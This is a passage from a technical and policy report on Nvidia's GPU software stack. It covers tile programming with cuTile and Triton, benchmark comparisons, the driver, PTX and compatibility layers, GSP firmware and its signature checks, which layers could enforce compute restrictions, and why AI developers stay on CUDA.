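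Blackwell then added a new memory. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran describe 256 KB of "tensor memory" on each SM, which holds the tensor cores' running totals so that they no longer fill the registers. The totals of a 256 × 256 tile in 32-bit numbers would occupy it exactly. The older instructions for moving data cannot reach tensor memory, so kernel programmers had to learn a new set. MLC's *GEMM Data Pipeline on Blackwell* traces the route of a matrix multiplication through the chip:

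1. The TMA copies slices of both inputs from main memory to shared memory.
2. The tensor cores multiply them and add the products to the totals in tensor memory.
3. When a tile is finished, threads load its totals into registers and convert them to the output format.
4. The threads write the converted numbers to shared memory, and the TMA copies them to main memory.

A fast kernel overlaps these steps, with the TMA fetching the next pair of slices while the tensor cores work on the current one. In the 128 × 128 example, a pair takes 32 KB, so a block has room for up to seven pairs. The programmer has to track which buffers are full and which are free, using barriers that both the threads and the copy hardware can signal. A mistake can corrupt the result or make the kernel hang.

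CUDA's thread-by-thread style fits such a kernel badly, because the threads of a block no longer all do the same job. The Nvidia slides include a C++ matrix kernel written to get full speed from a Blackwell chip. It is about a hundred lines long and is labeled "non-portable" in its heading.

*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) provides some evidence that older code can use newer chips poorly. The researchers wrote a matrix kernel with WMMA, a C++ interface that lets a warp use the tensor cores, and compared it with Nvidia's library cuBLAS on the same 4,096 × 4,096 problem in 16-bit numbers. The kernel reached 21 per cent of the library's speed on an H100, a Hopper chip, and 13 per cent on the B200. One kernel cannot represent everything that experts write in C++, and Nvidia's CUTLASS templates give them access to the newer hardware.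 But this kernel fell further behind cuBLAS on the B200 even though it used tensor cores and overlapped its copies.

### FlashAttention

Tiling can also reduce memory traffic between operations. In attention, a language model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others in the text. For a text of *N* tokens, this produces an *N* × *N* table of scores. A function called softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, and the model uses them to average information from the tokens.

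In one test by Yadav and colleagues, with 4,096 tokens, 32 attention units and eight texts at once, these tables have 4.3 billion entries and take up 8.6 GB in 16-bit numbers. A simple program writes them to main memory after one kernel and reads them back in the next. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and others published in 2022, processes the scores tile by tile on the SM and never stores the full tables.

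Softmax complicates this, because each weight depends on the sum of a whole row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum *m* and a running sum for each row. When a new tile contains a larger score *m*′, FlashAttention multiplies the earlier totals by e<sup>*m* − *m*′</sup> to put them on the new scale. The final result is the same as processing the whole row at once, apart from rounding. On the B200, Yadav and colleagues measured 25 TFLOP/s for the simple program and 401 for FlashAttention-2, the 2023 version, a sixteenfold gain with hardly any reduction in arithmetic.

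### CUDA Tile

Nvidia's response to the growing difficulty of such kernels was CUDA Tile, which it released with CUDA 13.1 in December 2025. NVIDIA described that version as the largest update to the platform since its invention. The programmer divides the data into tiles and states what to do with them, and the compiler assigns the work to threads. In cuTile Python, the first language for it, a simplified version of Nvidia's matrix kernel looks like this:

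```
@ct.kernel
def matmul(A, B, C, T: ct.Constant[int], S: ct.Constant[int]):
    row, col = ct.bid(0), ct.bid(1)
    total = ct.full((T, T), 0, dtype=ct.float32)
    for k in range(ct.num_tiles(A, axis=1, shape=(T, S))):
        a = ct.load(A, index=(row, k), shape=(T, S)).astype(ct.tfloat32)
        b = ct.load(B, index=(k, col), shape=(S, T)).astype(ct.tfloat32)
        total = ct.mma(a, b, total)
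    ct.store(C, index=(row, col), tile=total)
```

With *T* = 128 and *S* = 32, the code follows the five steps of the tiled multiplication. `ct.bid` gives the position of the block in the grid, `ct.load` fetches a slice, and `ct.mma` multiplies two slices and adds the product to the total. The kernel contains no thread index, no shared memory and no barrier. It also doesn't need a test like `if (i < n)` when it stores its result, because cuTile ignores writes beyond the edge of an array.

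The compiler makes the decisions that a C++ programmer would otherwise make. It chooses whether a tile goes into registers, shared memory or tensor memory, how to arrange it there, which copy method to use, and how to divide the arithmetic. Programmers still choose the tile sizes and can give hints, such as how many neighbouring blocks should cooperate on a particular chip.

cuTile is built on Tile IR, a new intermediate instruction set that Nvidia placed beside PTX. A PTX program specifies what each thread does, while a single Tile IR instruction can multiply two whole tiles. An application can include code in either form, and Nvidia's driver translates it for the GPU in the machine, which may be a chip that did not exist when the programmer wrote the kernel. Nvidia has published the Tile IR format and its specification as open source, so developers of other languages can generate Tile IR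 too. The compiler that turns Tile IR into machine code comes with Nvidia's toolkit.

The first version ran only on Blackwell. CUDA 13.2 extended it to the older Ampere and Ada chips, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA 13.2 Introduces Enhanced CUDA Tile Support and New Python Features*. The next release added tile programming in C++ and support for Hopper, daily.dev's *NVIDIA CUDA 13.3 Enhances GPU Development* reports. A Julia version appeared in March 2026, and NVIDIA's *cuTile* series of articles had covered a Rust version by September. The Rust version gives each block access only to its own slice of the output, which prevents blocks from overwriting one another's results.

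CUDA 13.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 4 November, lets tile kernels exchange data directly with other GPUs over NVLink. It also previews a way for tile kernels to call functions written in the older thread-by-thread style. Programmers could then write most of a kernel in tiles and use individual threads only for the parts that don't suit tiles. Until that feature is finished, they have to put those parts in separate kernels, which usually means writing data to main memory and reading it back an extra time.

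### Triton had the idea earlier

Philippe Tillet, H. T. Kung and David Cox published Triton in 2019, and the Nvidia slides credit them with bringing tile programming to GPUs. OpenAI later developed Triton further. A Triton kernel is also a Python function that handles one tile per block, and the compiler assigns the work to threads. Triton exposes slightly more of the hardware, letting the programmer set the number of warps in a block and how many slices to fetch in advance.

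In the usual Triton style, a kernel calculates a separate memory address for every element of a tile, or 4,096 addresses for a 128 × 32 tile. That works for irregular data, but it hides from the compiler that most tiles are plain rectangles. Newer Triton code can instead describe the rectangle once and let the TMA fetch it. cuTile kernels work with rectangles from the start.

Triton normally compiles to PTX. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a backend that produces Tile IR instead. Developers can choose the backend separately for each kernel. At release, it ran only on Blackwell, lacked some of Triton's operations and was slow on kernels written in the address-by-address style.

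Yadav and colleagues measured how the approaches perform on the 16-bit 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication. The B200's peak for that format is 2,250 TFLOP/s.

| How the programmer wrote it | Lines in the kernel | Speed on a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| A call to cuBLAS | 1 | 1,519 TFLOP/s |
| Triton | 53 | 1,067 TFLOP/s |
| cuTile Python | 22 | 962 TFLOP/s |
| C++ with WMMA | 123 | 193 TFLOP/s |
| C++ without tensor cores | 32 | 8 TFLOP/s |

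The programs in both tile languages run much faster than the C++ kernels and need less code than the WMMA one, but neither matches Nvidia's library. All five programs do the same number of FLOP, but the slowest takes about 190 times as long as the fastest. Running time is therefore as poor a way to meter AI work as the number of threads.

Matrix multiplication is a favourable case for tiles. Cui and colleagues wrote matching Triton and cuTile kernels for 45 common AI operations and tuned both by trying many tile sizes. Triton was faster on 37 of them, though the difference was at most 10 per cent on 17 of the 45. On average, Triton was twice as fast as PyTorch's standard routines, and cuTile was 1.58 times as fast. cuTile did best on regular work such as matrix multiplication and attention.

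cuTile was weakest at irregular indexing. In one kernel that moves 8-bit numbers to new positions, it executed 17 times as many instructions as Triton. The cuTile compiler added checks for negative numbers to every index calculation, although the indices could never be negative. It also split the loads into many small requests instead of a few wide ones. A C++ programmer could have rewritten the code responsible, but changing the tile size in cuTile doesn't fix either problem.

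Compiler faults of this kind can disappear with an update. In April, Yadav and colleagues reported that Triton was 11 per cent faster than cuTile at 16-bit matrix multiplication. In September, Cui and colleagues found cuTile 12 per cent faster, using newer software and matrices of a different shape. Few kernels in either language came close to the chip's limits. After tuning, only seven of the 45 Triton kernels and five of the cuTile ones averaged at least 80 per cent of the roofline.

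### Portable across Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's main promise in return for this loss of control is portability. A tile kernel does not mention warps, tensor memory or a particular tensor-core instruction, so Nvidia can redesign all of them and update the compiler to match. Companies would no longer have to rewrite their most important kernels for every generation of chips.

So far, a kernel may work on another Nvidia chip but run slowly there. Yadav and colleagues tested one cuTile attention kernel on two Blackwell products. On the B200 it reached 1,007 TFLOP/s, two and a half times the speed of FlashAttention-2. On the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller professional card, it reached 179 TFLOP/s, barely half the speed of FlashAttention-2 there. They suggest that Nvidia had optimised its compiler mainly for the data-centre chip. The smaller card also has less than half as much shared memory per block. FlashAttention-2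 is a somewhat weak baseline on the B200, because it is older than Blackwell and does not use tensor memory. In matrix multiplication, Triton's relative performance varied less, at 62 to 101 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS across three Nvidia chips.

CUDA Tile also makes code portable only across Nvidia's own tensor cores, while Triton and another tile language, TileLang, can produce code for other companies' chips too. Another chip company could write a compiler for Tile IR because the format is public, but Nvidia controls the specification and can change it to suit its next GPU. For a team that uses only Nvidia hardware, cuTile removes much of the work of moving to a new GPU generation, which might otherwise have led the team to consider a different supplier.

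## What software lies between an AI model and the chip, and who controls each layer?

A researcher using PyTorch can multiply two matrices with one short line:

```
C = A @ B
```

Suppose A and B are the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from the earlier examples, contain 16-bit numbers and are already in the memory of a B200. At the speed Yadav and colleagues measured for cuBLAS, the arithmetic takes about 90 microseconds. Before it starts, the request goes through several layers of software:

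1. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and what number format they use, reserves memory for C, and selects a routine. For an ordinary matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU, that routine normally comes from cuBLAS.
2. cuBLAS picks one of its ready-made kernels and works out the size of the grid.
3. The CUDA runtime, a library for common tasks such as copying memory and launching kernels, passes the launch to the driver.
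4. The part of the driver that runs inside the application makes sure the kernel's machine code is on the GPU and adds the launch to a queue.
5. The GPU reads the queue, and its scheduling hardware sends the blocks to the SMs.

Two more layers do most of their work before the researcher's line runs. The part of the driver inside the operating system gives the program its memory and queue, and firmware on a control processor in the GPU prepares the chip to serve them. After that, launches normally bypass both layers. The part of the driver inside the application writes each launch into memory that the GPU can read, then notifies the GPU by writing to a register called the doorbell. This saves time on every launch, but it also means that the operating-system part of the driver does not receive a list of the kernels that run.

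### cuBLAS, cuDNN and generated kernels

cuBLAS contains many kernels for what is mathematically a single operation, because the fastest tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the chip. A built-in rule of thumb chooses among them. Nvidia keeps the source closed, so developers have to trust both the choice and the kernel.

That trust is occasionally misplaced. The release notes in Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* describe a fault that could make a cuBLAS matrix routine return wrong numbers on Hopper and newer chips. The fault affected one group of algorithms when they split the inner dimension of the multiplication in certain ways. Nvidia introduced it in CUDA 12.6 Update 2 and fixed it only in 13.4 Update 1. Until then, developers who knew of the problem could avoid the faulty algorithms but could not repair them.

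Calls to cuBLAS also don't reliably show what arithmetic the chip performs. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, for which AI chips have relatively few circuits. cuBLAS can split these numbers into less precise pieces, multiply the pieces on the tensor cores and combine the results. NVIDIA reports up to 175 TFLOP/s of 64-bit matrix multiplication on a B200 this way. A meter in cuBLAS would count one 64-bit multiplication where a counter on the chip would register many less precise ones.

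cuDNN covers operations particular to neural networks, such as attention and the convolutions in image-recognition models. It can join several steps in one kernel, which saves trips to main memory. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* warns that each version of cuDNN needs a certain version of cuBLAS, so a team that updates one may have to update the other.

Developers can bypass both libraries. Engineers can adapt Nvidia's open-source CUTLASS templates to operations that cuBLAS does not offer. PyTorch's own compiler, `torch.compile`, writes Triton kernels automatically. By default, it mostly does this for the smaller operations around a matrix multiplication and leaves the multiplication itself to cuBLAS. On request, it can time Triton and CUTLASS versions against cuBLAS and keep the fastest. The researcher's line of Python stays the same, so they may not know which company's kernel ran.

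### NCCL and traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs work on one model, NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library, joins the chain.

Suppose engineers divide the multiplication among four GPUs by cutting its inner dimension into quarters. Each GPU holds 1,024 columns of A and the matching 1,024 rows of B, and multiplies them to get a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of partial sums. C is the sum of the four partial matrices, and each GPU usually needs all of it for the next layer of the model. Programmers use the term "all-reduce" for adding the matrices and giving every GPU the result.

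One way to do it is to arrange the GPUs in a ring and cut each partial matrix into four pieces. In each of three rounds, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then has the finished total for a different quarter of C, and three more rounds pass the finished quarters around the ring. With *n* GPUs and a matrix of *S* bytes, each GPU sends

2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes.

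C takes up 33.6 MB in 16-bit numbers, so each of the four GPUs sends about 50 MB. With a thousand GPUs, each would send 67 MB. Adding GPUs hardly increases the traffic per GPU, but it does increase the number of rounds, so NCCL also uses other patterns.

NCCL does the additions with its own kernels, which occupy some of the SMs. It sends data over NVLink where it can and over the data centre's network otherwise. A monitor in NCCL could record how many GPUs work together and how much data they exchange, which would help distinguish a large training run from thousands of small unrelated jobs. But NCCL is open source, so a company could remove the monitor and recompile the library.

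### From source code to machine code

cuBLAS kernels arrive as finished code, but somebody has to compile every kernel at some point. GPUs of different generations have different machine instructions, which Nvidia changes when it redesigns the hardware. A program for one generation would therefore be useless on the next if it contained only machine code.

Nvidia's answer is PTX, an instruction set for an imaginary processor. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how its compiler, `nvcc`, separates a source file into CPU and GPU code, gives the CPU code to an ordinary compiler, and turns the GPU code into PTX. A second program, `ptxas`, turns the PTX into machine code for a particular chip. In PTX, the index calculation from the addition kernel looks like this:

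```
mov.u32     %r1, %ctaid.x;
mov.u32     %r2, %ntid.x;
mov.u32     %r3, %tid.x;
mad.lo.s32  %r4, %r1, %r2, %r3;
```

The first three lines fetch the block's number, the block's size and the thread's position within the block. The last line multiplies the block's number by its size and adds the thread's position. These instructions would look much the same for a GPU from 2010 or 2026, but the machine code would differ.

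Nvidia labels its chips with a two-part number, the compute capability. The H100 is 9.0, the B200 is 10.0, and Rubin is 10.7. Machine code for one chip also runs on chips with the same first number and an equal or higher second number. Code for 8.6 runs on an 8.9 chip, but not on an 8.0 or 9.0 chip. PTX is more flexible because the driver can translate it for any chip with an equal or higher compute capability.

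A program file can carry both forms in a container that Nvidia calls a fatbin. Nvidia's example fatbin contains machine code for 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, and PTX for 7.0. It would work on different GPUs as follows.

| GPU | Compute capability | What the GPU runs |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 7.0 | The machine code for 7.0 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 8.0 | The machine code for 8.0 |
| RTX 4000 Ada | 8.9 | The machine code for 8.6 |
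| H100 (Hopper) | 9.0 | PTX, translated by the driver |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 10.0 | PTX, translated by the driver |
| Rubin | 10.7 | PTX, translated by the driver |

The program's developer did not need to know anything about the last three chips. For each new chip, Nvidia releases a driver that includes a translator for it. The driver translates the old PTX when the program starts or first uses the kernel, which programmers call just-in-time compilation. This delays the first run, so the driver keeps a copy of the result. Nvidia has the driver discard these copies after an upgrade so that old programs benefit from improvements in the translator.

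Translated PTX works on a new chip, but it may be slow because PTX from the Volta era cannot contain instructions for hardware Nvidia added later, such as the TMA or tensor memory. The rule about higher numbers also has an exception. Hopper's fastest matrix instructions belong to a special version of PTX that works only on Hopper, and Blackwell has similar special versions. Engineers who want full speed from the tensor cores therefore often give up the guarantee that their kernel will run on the next generation. Nvidia writes new kernels for its own libraries, and it added Rubin support to cuBLAS in CUDA 13.4.

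Nvidia documents PTX publicly, so anyone can write a compiler that produces it, as OpenAI did with Triton. But Nvidia does not support machine code that others generate or edit, and it promises compatibility only for the output of its own tools. A team can replace every layer down to PTX and still depend on a closed Nvidia program to turn PTX into machine code.

### Which versions work together

The toolkit and the driver have separate version numbers, and as of CUDA 13.4, Nvidia no longer packages them together on Linux. Programs built with any CUDA 13 toolkit need driver 580 or later, and those built with CUDA 12 need 525 or later. Other compatibility rules depend on whether the toolkit or the driver is newer.

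| Situation | Does the program run? |
|---|---|
| The driver is newer than the toolkit that built the program | Yes |
| The toolkit is newer than the driver, but has the same major version | Usually, but without features that need a newer driver |
| The toolkit belongs to a newer major version than the driver | Only with an extra Nvidia package, mainly on data-centre GPUs |
| The GPU is newer than the program | Yes, if the program contains suitable PTX or machine code |
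| The GPU is newer than the driver | No, until the owner updates the driver |

The driver translates PTX into machine code, and an old driver may not recognise PTX from a new toolkit. NVIDIA therefore tells developers who rely on older drivers to include machine code for the chips they plan to use.

The extra package exists because data centre operators dislike changing software inside the operating system, which they have to test at length. According to NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility*, it contains the library `libcuda`, the PTX translator, an assembler for Tile IR and a few helper files. These make up the application part of a newer driver, while the operating-system part stays as it was. The package for CUDA 13.5, for instance, contains libraries from driver 620 but works with driver 535, which dates from 2023. It does not work with some versions in between, including 570 and 590.

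To use the package, an ordinary user can put the files in their own directory and set an environment variable that makes programs look there first. This is convenient for researchers on shared machines, but it also makes `libcuda` a weak place for a restriction. A user can avoid a restriction in the installed version by running a program with a different version, as long as Nvidia has released a compatible one without the restriction.

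Writing a new application part from scratch is much harder, but volunteers have done it for graphics. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) describes NVK, an independent driver library for Nvidia chips that had just passed the official tests for Vulkan 1.0, a widely used graphics interface. Its developers wrote their own compiler for Nvidia's machine code. With it, one program ran at over 1,000 frames per second, up from 20 with the volunteers' previous compiler. At the time, the driver could not yet run general computing tasks. NVK shows that a replacement is possible even when the source is closed and the machine code is undocumented, but a graphics driver is a long way from matching cuBLAS on the latest tensor cores.

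### What Nvidia opened in 2022

The operating-system part of the driver consists of several modules that Linux loads into its kernel. They have full privileges on the machine and control which programs can use the GPU and what memory each one gets. For most of CUDA's history, Nvidia distributed them only as compiled code, without the source, which annoyed Linux developers.

In May 2022, with driver version 515, NVIDIA published the source code of these modules under licences that let anyone modify and redistribute them. This let Linux distributors package the modules themselves and let engineers trace problems through the code. NVIDIA did not publish the source code of the parts that run inside applications, including CUDA's.

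By then, Nvidia had moved much of the modules' work to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor beside the SMs that manages the chip. Nvidia's GPUs have included a GSP since the Turing chips of 2018. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the core of its driver, the Resource Manager, now runs partly on the CPU and partly on the GSP. The CPU portion is in the open modules, while the GSP portion is closed firmware.

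Hector Martin, a Linux developer, looked at the firmware after the announcement and estimated that its 34 MB contained almost 900 functions. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reports his complaint that the open driver mostly calls into it. Martin suggested one possible reason, that patents and licence agreements may prevent Nvidia from publishing parts of the code. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* gives a technical reason, that a processor on the GPU can reach the chip's internals with less delay than the CPU can. Neither explanation involves controlling customers, although moving code into firmware did make it easier for Nvidia to control them.

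The GSP starts up the GPU's other units, manages memory and queues, and sets clock speeds. When a program requests GPU memory, the open module may send the GSP a request and wait for a reply. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted this traffic on an H100 and decoded 1,588 types of command. The GSP is not involved in most of a kernel's execution, because launches go straight into the queue, but a program needs the GSP to get a queue.

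Even drivers that Nvidia did not write depend on this firmware. Volunteers built Nouveau, an independent Linux driver, by studying how Nvidia's chips behave. According to a talk by Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics code, Nouveau could not run recent Nvidia GPUs at full speed until Nvidia allowed it to use the GSP firmware. Corbet reports that Airlie considered this a big improvement, but one with drawbacks. The firmware is a large closed component that Nouveau's developers cannot alter. Nvidia leaves many of its functions undocumented and can change how drivers must call them from one version to the next.

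NVIDIA has since made the open modules the default installation, and Blackwell and later chips work only with them. For chips from Turing to Hopper, the company has also offered a closed version, which it builds from the same source code. NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* now describes the modules simply as open source.

On those older chips, an administrator who uses the closed modules may be able to turn off the GSP firmware, and the CPU then takes over its tasks. The open modules cannot work without the GSP. Owners of Blackwell chips can therefore read and change more of the driver than GPU owners could ten years ago, but they can no longer run the GPU without the GSP.

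An owner who changes the open modules also has to match them to the rest of the driver. NVIDIA requires the modules, firmware and application part to come from the same release, except in combinations it tests for the compatibility package. A company that maintained its own version of the modules would have to carry its changes over to each new release.

### How the GPU checks its firmware

The owner of a machine can delete or replace the firmware files, because they are on the host's disk with the rest of the driver. But the GPU checks each piece of firmware for Nvidia's digital signature before starting it, so it will not run altered firmware.

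To sign an image, Nvidia first calculates its hash, a 384-bit number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the image. It then combines the hash *h* with a secret number *d*. In RSA, the signature method that Nvidia uses here, the signature is, leaving out some padding,

*s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*,

where *n* is a public number of 3,072 bits. Anyone can check the result with a second public number *e*, because *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* gives back *h*. If it equals the hash of the image, somebody who has *d* signed exactly this image. An owner who changes the firmware gets a different hash and would need *d* to make a matching signature. Only Nvidia is supposed to have it.

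A check is useful only if an attacker cannot remove it. On Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips, the first program to run comes from read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes what follows:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a separate small processor, starts from this memory as soon as the GPU has power. It does not need the host's CPU.
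2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready. It then sends a message with the location of a small first-stage program for the GSP, the program's hash and signature, and the public key for checking them.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first-stage program only if it is valid.
4. The first-stage program loads the much larger GSP firmware, checks it in turn and starts it.

Engineers call this a chain of trust, because each program checks the next before handing over control. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP also has to check that the key is Nvidia's, probably by comparing it with a value fixed in the chip. Otherwise an attacker could sign new firmware with another key and send that key with it.

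According to Gu and colleagues, some boards start the chain of checks one step earlier, with a security chip outside the GPU that checks the FSP's own firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that once firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset.

Signature checks are older than Hopper. On Ampere, a signed program stored on the card checks the firmware of the GPU's other control processors after a reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The driver then has to guide the GSP through several more stages. On Hopper, Nvidia replaced those stages with the single message to the FSP.

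Servers check their operating system in a similar way, but a server's owner can usually add a key to the list that the machine accepts. The owner can then sign a modified Linux module with that key and load it. Nvidia offers no such option for the GPU's firmware, so owners can install only releases that the chip accepts.

The firmware already controls settings that affect what a customer can do with a chip. The Linux kernel documentation calls them "knobs". Its examples include memory error correction, the NVLink configuration, and the mode in which several virtual machines share a GPU. Each knob has a value for the current session and another that the GPU stores for later starts. Software can read and change knobs through the FSP without new firmware. If Nvidia added a knob for a new restriction, it could write the FSP's firmware so that only a signed request would change that knob.

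Host software has some access to the chip that bypasses the GSP. The GPU exposes some of its control registers to the host as if they were memory. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in this range on an H100. In ordinary operation, 8 per cent returned a value other than zero and 80 per cent returned an error. When they turned on confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the machine's operator, only 1,042 positions returned a value. Nvidia does not publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them would let a modified driver avoid the firmware.

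A signature on firmware proves only that Nvidia approved it. Approved firmware can still contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and Nvidia could approve firmware that restricts a chip as easily as firmware that fixes one.

### Who controls each layer

The table brings the layers together, from the model down to the silicon. A layer can block only work that passes through it.

| Layer | Information available there | What it could block | Open source? | Can the user replace it? | Who can change it |
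|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | The model, its layers and the training loop | Any operation in the model | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | The size and format of each operation | Those operations | No | Yes, often at some cost in speed | Nvidia |
| Triton and CUTLASS | The source of each kernel | Compiling a kernel | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| NCCL | Which GPUs exchange data, and how much | Exchanges in large groups | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
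| CUDA runtime | Launches and memory copies | Either of these | No | Yes, by calling the driver directly | Nvidia |
| Driver, application part | The code of each kernel and most launches | Loading, translating or launching a kernel | No | Easily with another Nvidia version, otherwise with great effort | Nvidia |
| Driver, operating-system part | Which programs use the GPU, their memory and queues | A program's access to the GPU | Yes | Yes, with administrator rights | Anyone, on their own machine |
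| GSP firmware | Memory, queues, clock speeds and power, and possibly instruction counts | Starting the GPU, creating a queue, running at full speed | No | Only with another version signed by Nvidia | Nvidia |
| FSP boot memory | Firmware images and their signatures | Starting any firmware | No | No | Nobody after manufacture |
| SMs | Every instruction, but not its purpose | Only what the designers built in | No | Only by buying another chip | Nvidia, in later chips |

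Hardware counters supply the instruction counts. Programmers read these counters with Nvidia's tools to find out why a kernel is slow. Nvidia turns them off when a GPU runs in full confidential mode, because they could reveal something about the customer's work.

PyTorch is the best place to find out what a computation is for, because its code contains the structure of the model and handles training differently from ordinary use. It is also the easiest layer to change, since anyone can edit the source. The GSP firmware is the hardest to change, but it provides much cruder information. A chip that draws full power for weeks may be training a language model or simulating the climate. Regulators who want a control that is hard to remove would therefore have to accept less information about the computation, or find a way to combine the firmware with evidence from higher layers.

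Replacing a layer can be expensive. Going by the speeds Yadav and colleagues measured, a company that replaced cuBLAS with Triton for this multiplication would need over 40 per cent more GPU time. It might accept that to escape a serious restriction, but probably not a minor one. Replacing the application part of the driver would take a skilled team much longer. Still, a sufficiently motivated developer can solve these problems with labour and money. To get around a signature check, however, a developer needs Nvidia's secret key, a mistake in the firmware or the hardware, or a different chip, however many programmers it has.

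Nvidia can write and sign new firmware whenever it likes, but it relies on owners to install it. This is hardly an obstacle for chips it has not yet sold, because a new generation needs a new driver, and the GSP firmware comes with it. It is a bigger obstacle for chips already in data centres. With the compatibility package, an H100 can run programs made with CUDA 13.5 on driver 535, whose modules use the GSP firmware from their own release. The owner can therefore use Nvidia's programming tools of November 2026 without any of the functions Nvidia has added to the GSP firmware since that driver branch.

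## What keeps AI developers on CUDA, and how good are the alternatives?

The line `C = A @ B` also works on a GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival. PyTorch calls AMD's matrix library instead of cuBLAS, and the researcher doesn't have to rename the device because PyTorch still refers to it as "cuda". For people who work only in PyTorch, the obstacles to leaving Nvidia are mostly in the software layers below the model or outside the software.

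### How AI compute divides among chip makers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. The figures are rough because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from revenue, according to the *Methodology* for its sales data. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so if the figures are about right, somewhat under 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity does without it.

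Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google had the most, thanks to its own TPUs. The same five companies provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. Nvidia's largest customers therefore include companies that design competing chips.

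Smaller users seem to depend on Nvidia much more. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), published by an investment firm, counts how often openly published AI research cites each kind of chip. It projects 49,339 citations for 2026, of which 44,715, or 91 per cent, are for Nvidia's chips. The index counts a university paper the same as one from Google, and the largest developers seldom reveal which chips they used. It is therefore a better guide to what many research groups use than to each chip's share of total computing power.

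In China, Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments fell to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 per cent, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had claimed 95 per cent before American sanctions. The sanctions and Chinese government pressure probably explain most of the fall, so it is weak evidence about how easily developers would leave CUDA by choice.

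### Why developers stay

Companies and universities have accumulated almost twenty years of CUDA code. Translating it into AMD's version of C++ is often easy, but a kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip may run slowly after translation. Existing code therefore makes leaving CUDA much harder for organizations with many specialized kernels than for those with ordinary PyTorch models.

Tuned libraries are harder to replace. A competitor to cuBLAS needs fast kernels for thousands of matrix shapes in several number formats, and users notice if even one shape is slow. Nvidia has spent years finding and fixing these slow cases.

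The skills of CUDA programmers carry over fairly well to AMD's GPUs, because those also have blocks, shared memory and barriers. Knowledge of a particular Nvidia chip doesn't carry over, but CUDA programmers had to relearn much of that for Hopper and Blackwell anyway. Nvidia's advantage in trained programmers is therefore probably smaller than its count of 11 million developers suggests.

Debugging and monitoring tools matter more in large data centres. Meta had to build some of these tools itself when it began training models on AMD GPUs, as Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*. Some GPUs occasionally produce wrong numbers without crashing. To find these GPUs, Meta runs the same check on every GPU in a server and removes the server from use if one GPU's result differs from the others. Meta's screening caught more than twice as many of these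 errors as the chip vendor's own tool. The failure rate of training runs on Meta's AMD GPUs fell by more than half from its peak and was approaching the rate on its Nvidia GPUs, but was still higher.

New models also tend to work on Nvidia's chips first. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that most of the open-source software for running models changes about twice a week. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that what people call the CUDA moat has little to do with CUDA. Developers of open models choose layer sizes that suit Nvidia GPUs, so the models run best on that hardware.

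A model's layer sizes can suit one chip better than another. As a simplified example, suppose one chip multiplies matrices in pieces 128 numbers wide and another in pieces 256 wide. A layer 384 wide fits the first chip exactly, in three pieces. The second chip needs two pieces, which have room for 512, so it wastes a quarter of its arithmetic on padding. Rewriting the kernel in another language would not remove that waste. According to Patel, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, designed its V3 model for Hopper, and TPUs, though excellent chips, run DeepSeek's models badly.

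Nvidia's installed base, the GPUs it has sold that are already in use, helps keep developers on CUDA. A programmer who publishes a CUDA program can expect it to run on gaming cards, university clusters and every large cloud. This encourages programmers to write more CUDA programs, which give buyers another reason to choose Nvidia. A rival cannot overcome this advantage by translating CUDA code, because the advantage depends on what hardware other people own.

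### What the licence forbids

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement for CUDA 13.3, adds a legal obstacle. Users may not "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of the output" they generate with the toolkit "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Another clause lets developers use the toolkit to build applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs".

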